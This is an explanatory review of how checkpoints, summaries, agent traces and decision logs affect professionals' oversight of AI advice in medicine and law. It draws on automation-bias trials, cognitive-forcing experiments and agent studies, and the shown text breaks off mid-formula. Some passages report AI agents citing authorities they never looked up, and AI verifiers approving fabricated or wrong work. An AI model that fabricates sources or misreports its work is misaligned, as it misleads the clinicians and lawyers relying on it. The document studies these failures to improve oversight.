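# Checkpoints, summaries and decision logs in AI-assisted medical and legal decisions

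## What these aids are and how decision quality is measured

Doctors and lawyers now use AI systems to suggest diagnoses, draft patient records, search case law and prepare court filings. In most of this work, a professional still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Hospitals, law firms and software designers have therefore added checkpoints before a document goes out, short summaries of what the AI did, and logs of why someone took or refused its advice. They hope these aids will keep the professional's judgement sharp. Their success is hard to measure, because catching more of an AI's mistakes or feeling more confident doesn't necessarily mean that people make better decisions.

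### Four aids and three jobs

A checkpoint is a set point in a task where a person must judge the work before it continues. In medicine, a radiologist might have to enter a reading of a scan before seeing the software's. In law, the natural checkpoint is just before filing, when someone confirms that every case cited in a brief exists and supports the argument. People missed errors in citations long before chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests software that looks for invented citations. In that test, an AI agent found more than ten citation typos that the human authors of older briefs had missed. The longest brief in the collection had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. Checkpoints can also come partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares asking the user to confirm intermediate steps with the usual practice of asking once, at the end.

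An interim summary is a short account, during or after a task, of what the AI has read, done or concluded so far. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, uses a language model to draft the "hospital course", the part of a patient's record that describes what happened during a stay. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, the team found no agreed definition of a good hospital course and spent weeks writing its own, which calls for a summary that is complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation. A legal counterpart is a two-page digest of a day of witness testimony, which a litigator reads in place of the transcript.

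An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. A trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and stated reasons, shown to the user. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) follows several agents through one question about equipment leasing in Virginia, which took them between 19 and 174 steps. One agent, Grok 4.3, cited three authorities without querying CourtListener, a database of court decisions. A lawyer could learn this from the trace but not from the answer. A medical trace would list the notes, laboratory results and guideline pages that an agent opened before it proposed a dose.

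A decision log is a written record of what was decided, who decided it, why, and what advice the AI gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the ethicist Daniel Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, with a reason other than that the system produced it. In a law firm, the log might be a file note that names the associate who checked the authorities the AI cited, the database used and any cited cases the firm dropped.

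These aids can do three jobs: prompt thought, make checking easier, and leave a record. The same kind of aid can do different jobs depending on how it is used. A log that a doctor fills in before signing an order may prompt thought, while the same form filled in at the end of a shift can only leave a record. A checkpoint makes a lawyer pause but doesn't provide any material for checking the AI's work. A trace does provide it, but few people will read one with 174 steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen software developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb. Whether an aid works depends on the job it was meant to do, so a log that doesn't change any diagnoses may still be useful in a negligence claim.

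### Automation bias and the trial of planted errors

Most of these aids are meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

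Sánchez reviews an experiment for each half of the definition. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In the second, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that the weakness exists but not how much harm it does in practice.

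The cleanest test with a chatbot is a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle but clinically significant. According to the trial record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained doctors should have been able to identify them. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's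 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the top diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. These averages appear to include all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the groups scored equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the overall gap.

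Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The objection has force, because a false laboratory value or a mistaken letter from a specialist would also worsen a doctor's diagnosis, and nobody would call that a bias towards the source. The design cannot rule out this explanation because both groups had ChatGPT-4o, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). No group worked without AI or received the same errors from another source.

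A group without AI would help, but it would not settle which reading is right. Jabbour and colleagues measured a baseline without AI in a survey experiment with clinicians in 13 US states, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased model, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Both readings predict this drop, since bad information from any source should reduce accuracy.

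The readings differ on whether the source of the advice matters. If doctors defer to machines as such, the same false statement should do more harm under an AI label than under a colleague's name. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested almost exactly this in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, which was wrong in two cases, but half the participants believed it came from an AI. Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy, and the label made no significant difference, even though the radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse. Among the radiologists, 27.5% got the diagnosis wrong both times the advice was wrong, while 28.3% were never misled by it.

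That favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for X-rays in 2021. The unmarked cancers are evidence against their view, because the AI made no false statement there for anyone to believe (although an unmarked image does suggest that there is nothing to find). A second test would check whether doctors stop looking, by recording which results they open and which references they consult when the same advice comes from an AI and when it comes from a person. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. A colleague's early opinion might anchor them just as strongly, so that experiment would also need to compare advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a person.

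In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. This trial does not settle which reading is right either, because the ratings may have made physicians more alert or simply shown them which recommendations were wrong.

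The dispute matters less for the design of aids than for the choice of remedy. Under either reading, wrong advice reaches the final decision, and trained physicians do not reliably stop it. A warning about machines makes sense if machines are the problem, but if the problem is misinformation, physicians need a way to check what is true.

### The measures

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is the most common measure in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 16 of which reported it. Accuracy doesn't show how people reached their decisions, so researchers also count two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and its rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting right AI advice, and its rate is the share of right recommendations that people reject.

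The error detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices. It is often low when overreliance is high, but a person who notices an error may still fail to fix it. For example, a lawyer can spot that a cited case does not exist and replace it with one that does not support the point.

Simple counts of overreliance include people who agreed with a wrong AI but would have been wrong anyway. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice, and look only at cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Two other common measures are the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI, and the weight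 of advice, which is how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these two describe how much people follow the AI, not whether they should.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used the answer-first procedure. Answering first is itself a checkpoint, so the comparison group in these experiments had already received one of the aids. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay people or crowd workers, so caution is needed in applying their results to a hospital ward or a judge's chambers.

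Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated doctor who is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses gets about 80 of them right. False confidence is a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. When they redesigned the trace of a web-browsing agent, their twelve participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

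Time also matters because professionals have little of it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on a case and those without it spent 565. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the difference was not significant. The final measure is the outcome for the patient or party, such as whether the disease was caught in time or whether the client kept the house. Few researchers measure these outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomized more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without), but Sánchez notes that deaths were not an endpoint.

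### A hundred recommendations

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. An AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. For simplicity, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision. The table compares the reviewer alone, the reviewer with an aid that helps tell good advice from bad, and the reviewer with an aid that only makes them more suspicious of the AI's advice.

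| | No aid | Aid that sharpens judgement | Aid that breeds suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Error detection rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 82 | 88 | 82 |
| Average confidence | 82% | 88% | 88% |

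Both aids double the error detection rate, and a vendor could advertise either on that figure, but only the aid in the middle column improves decisions. With the aid in the last column, the reviewer catches six more errors but also rejects six more good recommendations, so accuracy stays at 82. Confidence rises by six points with both aids. That rise is justified only in the middle column, and the reviewer cannot tell the two cases apart by how confident they feel.

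The trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If only 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong and the reviewer's rates stay as they are in the table, accuracy is about 92% without an aid and about 86% with the suspicious one. Accepting every recommendation would give 95%.

An aid can still be useful if it leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Accepting a wrong recommendation, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, might do five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In that case, the unaided reviewer, who accepts 14 wrong recommendations and rejects 4 right ones, does 74 units of harm, while the suspicious reviewer, who accepts 8 and rejects 10, does 50. Someone has to choose this weighting before the trial, and it will differ between a cancer clinic and a contracts department.

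Real experiments have produced something close to the last column. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, and jars of beans to count, with advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately bad about half the time. They tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that argued for an answer without stating it. These aids tended to reduce reliance on both bad and good advice, and none significantly changed how often people got the law school questions right. The disclaimer did best, but it improved the balance between relying on good advice and relying on bad advice only on the law school questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to trust the AI than after the right one.

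People disagree about how these aids affect decisions. Supporters of the forced pause hold that cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, catches errors they would otherwise accept. Others hold that a good summary helps by reducing the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right. Sceptics of human review hold that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and that it can worsen results where the AI alone does better than people, as in research described in Medical Economics. The objection to all these aids is that they make people more confident in their decisions without improving them.

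## The view that a forced pause makes people catch more errors

The case for a forced pause starts from dual-process theory in psychology, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on habit and rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people tend to avoid it because it takes effort. On this view, people accept AI advice out of habit because the system is usually right, so they miss errors when it is wrong. A pause they cannot skip would interrupt the habit and make them think deliberately, and they would then catch the error.

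The argument can fail at any of these steps. A radiologist may agree with the software's suggestion after careful study rather than out of habit. A lawyer who has to wait 30 seconds before filing may spend the time reading email. Another may think hard about a cited case and still not know that a higher court has overruled it.

### Whether people judge AI advice by habit

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of how good an AI system is and follow its advice accordingly, rarely weighing each recommendation on its merits. This would explain why explaining the advice often fails to reduce overreliance, since people take the explanation as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine its content.

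AI advice also seems to make people less willing to say "I don't know". In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned money. Habit could explain this, but so could a considered belief that the AI knows the answer. In one of the experiments, higher stakes made people more willing to say "I don't know", with or without AI advice. People can evidently be more careful when they have a reason to be, and the forced pause depends on that.

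Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, and his team treat AI as a third system of thought because people often let it structure their reasoning and decisions, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. If so, a forced pause may achieve little, because someone who has left the reasoning to the AI may have none of their own to fall back on.

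The claim that habit leads to errors when advice is wrong is much better established. The experiments with radiologists and with physicians in Pakistan are both consistent with it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found the same in decisions about tutoring, where people who saw a wrong AI suggestion chose wrongly significantly more often than a control group who saw no suggestion. The dispute is over whether a pause makes people think, and whether thinking is enough to find the error.

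### Pauses in medicine before AI

Medicine had forced pauses long before it had AI advice. Surgical teams stop before the first incision to go through a checklist. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor stops before settling on a diagnosis and asks what else it could be. In structured reflection, the doctor lists the findings that fit each possible diagnosis and those that don't.

Most questions on a surgical checklist can be answered by someone in the room, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. In a diagnostic time-out, doctors look for flaws in their own reasoning, which they may lack the knowledge to see. Evidence that surgical checklists save lives would therefore not show that diagnostic time-outs work. Legal work involves both kinds of check. Confirming that a cited case exists is like an item on a surgical checklist, while judging whether the case supports the argument is closer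 to diagnosis.

*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* reports that physicians working through kidney cases improved their diagnoses significantly after they analysed their first ideas. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, although every case contained enough information to reach the right one. The study was small and had no group without a reasoning strategy, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

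A randomized trial of a forcing checklist found no benefit. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave medical students and doctors ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of them had to complete a checklist built on the word SLOW, with questions about whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). Most of the volunteers dropped out, leaving 76 people instead of the roughly 168 the researchers had wanted. Even so, the upper limit of the interval is a gain of only about half a case in ten.

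One possible reason is that the checklist, SLOW, did not measurably slow people down. The checklist group took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group 1,359, which is not a significant difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through the prompts. Yet in separate interviews, students and doctors who tried the tool felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate. Some did make safer plans after considering the opposite, even when their diagnosis had not improved, a benefit that a trial counting only correct diagnoses would miss.

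Other evidence from before AI is just as mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which Jenkins taught mental health professionals about cognitive errors and how to avoid them. They then made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Sherbino taught cognitive forcing to medical students and found no reduction in their errors. Both researchers tested lessons about pausing rather than a pause enforced at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which prompts at that moment improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

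Reflection can fail even when people carry it out. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on medical residents and dengue fever. The residents made errors by relying on what came quickly to mind, and reflecting on the case did not always correct those errors.

### The founding experiment with AI

Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another list. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing something already low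 in carbohydrate.

Two plain designs showed the suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave each replacement's flavour similarity and the carbohydrate it would save. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three designs used cognitive forcing:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
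- **Wait:** the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

In a baseline condition, people worked without AI. Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. Three of the 12 came with wrong advice.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
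| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best swap found, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap found, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. This is strong evidence that some of the overreliance came from inattention. But people without AI found the ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop caused by the wrong advice. None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment can't show whether answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds.

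Across all questions, forcing brought no significant gain over plain explanations. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the improvement on those questions should have raised the average for finding the ingredient by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that when the advice was good, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. This is a rough calculation, and the researchers did not report a test of that difference. Still, the result looks like the invented example of the aid that makes people suspicious, in which they reject more of both the bad advice and the good. The AI alone scored 75%, higher than every group.

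Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They liked working without AI least of all. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. People inclined to trust AI might well both like the system more and follow its bad advice, whether or not they had to pause.

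The researchers then split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking therefore improved almost as much at spotting the AI's mistake, but seem to have improved less at working out what to do instead, which in a hospital would mean choosing the right drug after rejecting the wrong one.

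### Pausing over an AI-written plan

Many AI tools now show users a step-by-step plan for completing a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forced pause helps people judge such plans. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. The researchers planted a fault in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts for those tasks followed the faulty plans.

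Participants rated how ready the output was, went through the pause, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted fault, or if it found no fault where there was none. Participants worked under one of four conditions:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it.
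- **What if (50 people):** they named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.
- **Control (60 people):** they clicked a "Proceed" button.

In the raw figures, people who examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and were the least likely to accept a faulty output. Ghosh and colleagues call this the most effective design, but it did significantly better than only the what-if questions, which had the worst results. No form of pause led to significantly higher accuracy than the "Proceed" button.

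An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. Adjusted for the task and participants' traits, accuracy was 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both types of question, 52% with "Proceed" and 58% with the what-if questions. This is the exact reverse of the raw order, although the appendix describes the two analyses as consistent. In the adjusted model, people also did better on the tasks with planted faults, whereas in the raw figures they did worse.

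The simplest explanation is that the model was predicting inaccurate feedback and the labels are reversed. If so, the assumptions question cut the error rate from 52% to 33%, a large improvement. If the labels are correct, the question made errors much more common. The appendix also gives two tests of the difference between the assumptions question and the control, with conflicting results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33). Until the researchers resolve these contradictions, the experiment is poor evidence for either side.

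Interviews with 12 other people give better evidence on whether a pause makes people think. Some had gone straight to the draft, and the questions made them inspect steps of the plan they had skipped. They also often went back to the source material, even if they had barely looked at it before. But thinking more did not reliably improve people's judgement. In the online experiment, the people who answered both sets of questions gave them the highest helpfulness ratings but were not significantly more accurate than the control group.

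### From nutrition tasks to medicine and law

Buçinca and colleagues studied online workers who were paid $2.50 per 15 minutes to judge photographs of meals, so the results may not apply to doctors or judges. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one task, with little at stake, but they expect the results to carry over because experts making critical decisions also rely on rules of thumb.

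Professionals do follow bad AI advice, but it doesn't follow that a forced pause makes them catch more errors. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online participants. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. Biased AI recommendations swayed both groups.

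A pause could work quite differently for professionals. Doctors have more knowledge to draw on than online workers, so stopping to think may reveal more. But their quick judgements are also better, because they rest on years of cases, so interrupting them may do more harm. The meal task also had one best answer, which the researchers calculated from data on flavour and carbohydrate, whereas a judge deciding on bail has no such answer to find. Trials with clinicians who use AI are a better test of forced pauses.

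People may also miss bias like that in the hotline experiment, however long they pause over a single case. If an AI recommends calling the police more often for Black men, each recommendation may look defensible when there are no other cases to compare it with. *Who Does What?* also cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

### What people do with the pause

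Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says she is disappointed by studies of forced pauses. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, researchers were wrong to assume that people were already thinking carefully. She suggests using the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline for how much attention alone can achieve. A designer with a sophisticated new explanation would then have to show that it works better than asking people to stop and think.

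Hullman considers people who reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs the harder problem. After a pause, they reach the same wrong answer. This is the strongest argument against the claim that deliberate thought finds the error, and it fits the finding that residents still got some dengue cases wrong after reflecting on them. A pause can still help, but only with errors that people already know enough to recognise.

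A pause alone sometimes helps. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), some users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation, but only when their trust in it was above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate. Other users, when their trust was below 5, saw a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking before its recommendation appeared. That delay didn't improve accuracy. Only the first delay gave users a recommendation to examine while they waited, but the two delays also applied at different levels of trust, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

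People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this approach with trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation did better than those who saw it first, mainly when the recommendation was wrong. One explanation the researchers offer is that answering first makes it easier to notice where the AI's advice conflicts with the facts of the case. People whose answer differs from the AI's also know that at least one of the two is wrong, which they wouldn't learn just by waiting 30 seconds.

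Another approach is to withhold part of the AI's explanation so that people have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the view that people need to be made to think, because full explanations demanded less of them. In tasks like these, a full explanation may simply let people see whether the answer is right.

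## The view that summaries help when they make checking cheap

If people miss errors mainly because checking is too much work, full explanations would help more than partial ones. On that view, an aid should reduce the time and effort needed to check an AI's output. If a doctor can confirm a dose by looking at one line of the patient's record, a forced pause may add little.

### The argument from verifiability

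Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. They count decisions as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Even an accurate description of how the AI reached its answer rarely achieves this.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. Even a poor adviser is useful when people can check its answers this easily. They imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose right answers people can always recognise. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

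A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the person has to choose the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit doesn't show which is nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Many clinical questions also require comparing options. A summary may show that a drug suits a patient without showing that it suits her better than the alternatives.

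Highlighted text is also enough to check some answers but not others. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source. Highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. A contract summary can mislead in the same way if it quotes several clauses accurately but leaves out the one that matters.

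Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and three did, but in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. The experiments without a gain included decisions about sepsis treatment and pretrial detention. Nobody can check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend by reading the file more carefully, so on this view no summary is likely to help much with decisions like that.

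Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking the explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when right answers paid more.

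Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. They suggest that explanations failed in earlier experiments with photographs of food because judging the explanation took about as much effort as judging the food. This account of overreliance is less pessimistic than the one behind the forced pause, since it implies that people will check if designers make checking worth the effort.

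This view also implies that people will check less as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, which may not behave like people. The reviewers caught 32% of flawed drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. When reviewers could choose how many lookups to make, 96% of reviews used either none or all nine, and the switch from nine to none came as the stated error rate fell from 5% to 2%. Making each lookup easier should keep checking worthwhile at lower error rates, but not once errors become rare enough.

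### What a summary should link to

Suppose an AI summarises a hospital stay by writing that the patient's kidneys have recovered and that she can restart her blood-pressure drug. A doctor who wants to check this has to search the record, just as they would without the summary. If the first claim links to the last three blood results and the second to the kidney specialist's note, the doctor can check both in a minute. A page and line reference beside each claim lets a reader check a digest of testimony in the same way. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports a small study in which links of this kind helped lay readers overcome errors in summaries of medical notes.

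However, providing links doesn't make people check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. They checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had attached the citations at random. Participants asked whatever they liked, so little depended on the answers, whereas a lawyer about to sign a brief has much more reason to check.

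*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI's answer, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

A working link may also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 language models and found that their links generally worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities tested, and it got worse when the models searched more. A lawyer could similarly be given a real case in the right area of law that doesn't support the argument. To check this quickly, she needs a link to the relevant passage, because otherwise she may have to search a 40-page judgment for it.

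Summaries of an agent's actions need similar links. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's work using a diagram of its steps. The diagram helped them find structural errors, such as a missing branch, but gave little help when a CV contained a fictional location. They reached the wrong judgement in 8 of 23 sessions. The researchers recommend linking every step to the exact data it used and produced. Better presentation alone may not be enough, since the redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy.

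What a summary should link to depends on how the error arose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origins of 44 failed runs in which an AI verifier had approved bad work. Wrong decisions accounted for 16 and fabrications for 16. Six began with information garbled in passing between parts of the system, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty brief. A checker needs the original source to catch a fabrication, and the user's original request to see that the agent was working on the wrong task.

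### Why early errors cost more

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to research a lease dispute, and at step 2 of 30 it mistakes her client, the tenant, for the landlord. The agent then searches for the wrong defences and drafts a memo around them. If she checks only at the end, she has to trace the mistake back through the steps, and the agent has to redo nearly everything. The source can be hard to find because the step people identify as decisive is often later than the one where the error first occurred, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

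In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a correction loses its value. They withheld a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a set point in the run. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as with full instructions. Supplying it halfway through raised it only to 44%, and by 70% of the way through, supplying it no longer helped.

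Other information stayed useful for longer. Telling the agent which data source to use helped a little until about halfway through, but telling it near the end was worse than never telling it. These experiments suggest that a lawyer should confirm the client, the court and the question at the start and can leave some details until later, although they tested missing instructions rather than a person's ability to spot mistakes.

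Agents can't be relied on to ask at the right time. In separate sessions where they were free to ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so 52% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 23% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they did ask, the first question came around the middle of the run on average. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a fixed checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent to notice its own uncertainty. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 16 professionals write instructions for long AI projects, proposes check-ins at milestones or when the agent meets an ambiguity.

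### A model of when to check

Checking after every step would catch errors early but take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Zhou and colleagues, in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to find the best compromise. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually followed the same cycle:

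1. **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

In the model, each step has a probability of success and each part of the cycle takes a certain amount of time. One error makes every later state wrong until someone corrects it. If a person confirms that a step is right, this also confirms all earlier steps in the model, so any later search starts from there.

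Suppose the work is known to be right up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(j) be the shortest expected time from step j to the end of the task, assuming the best choice of later checks. The expected time is then:

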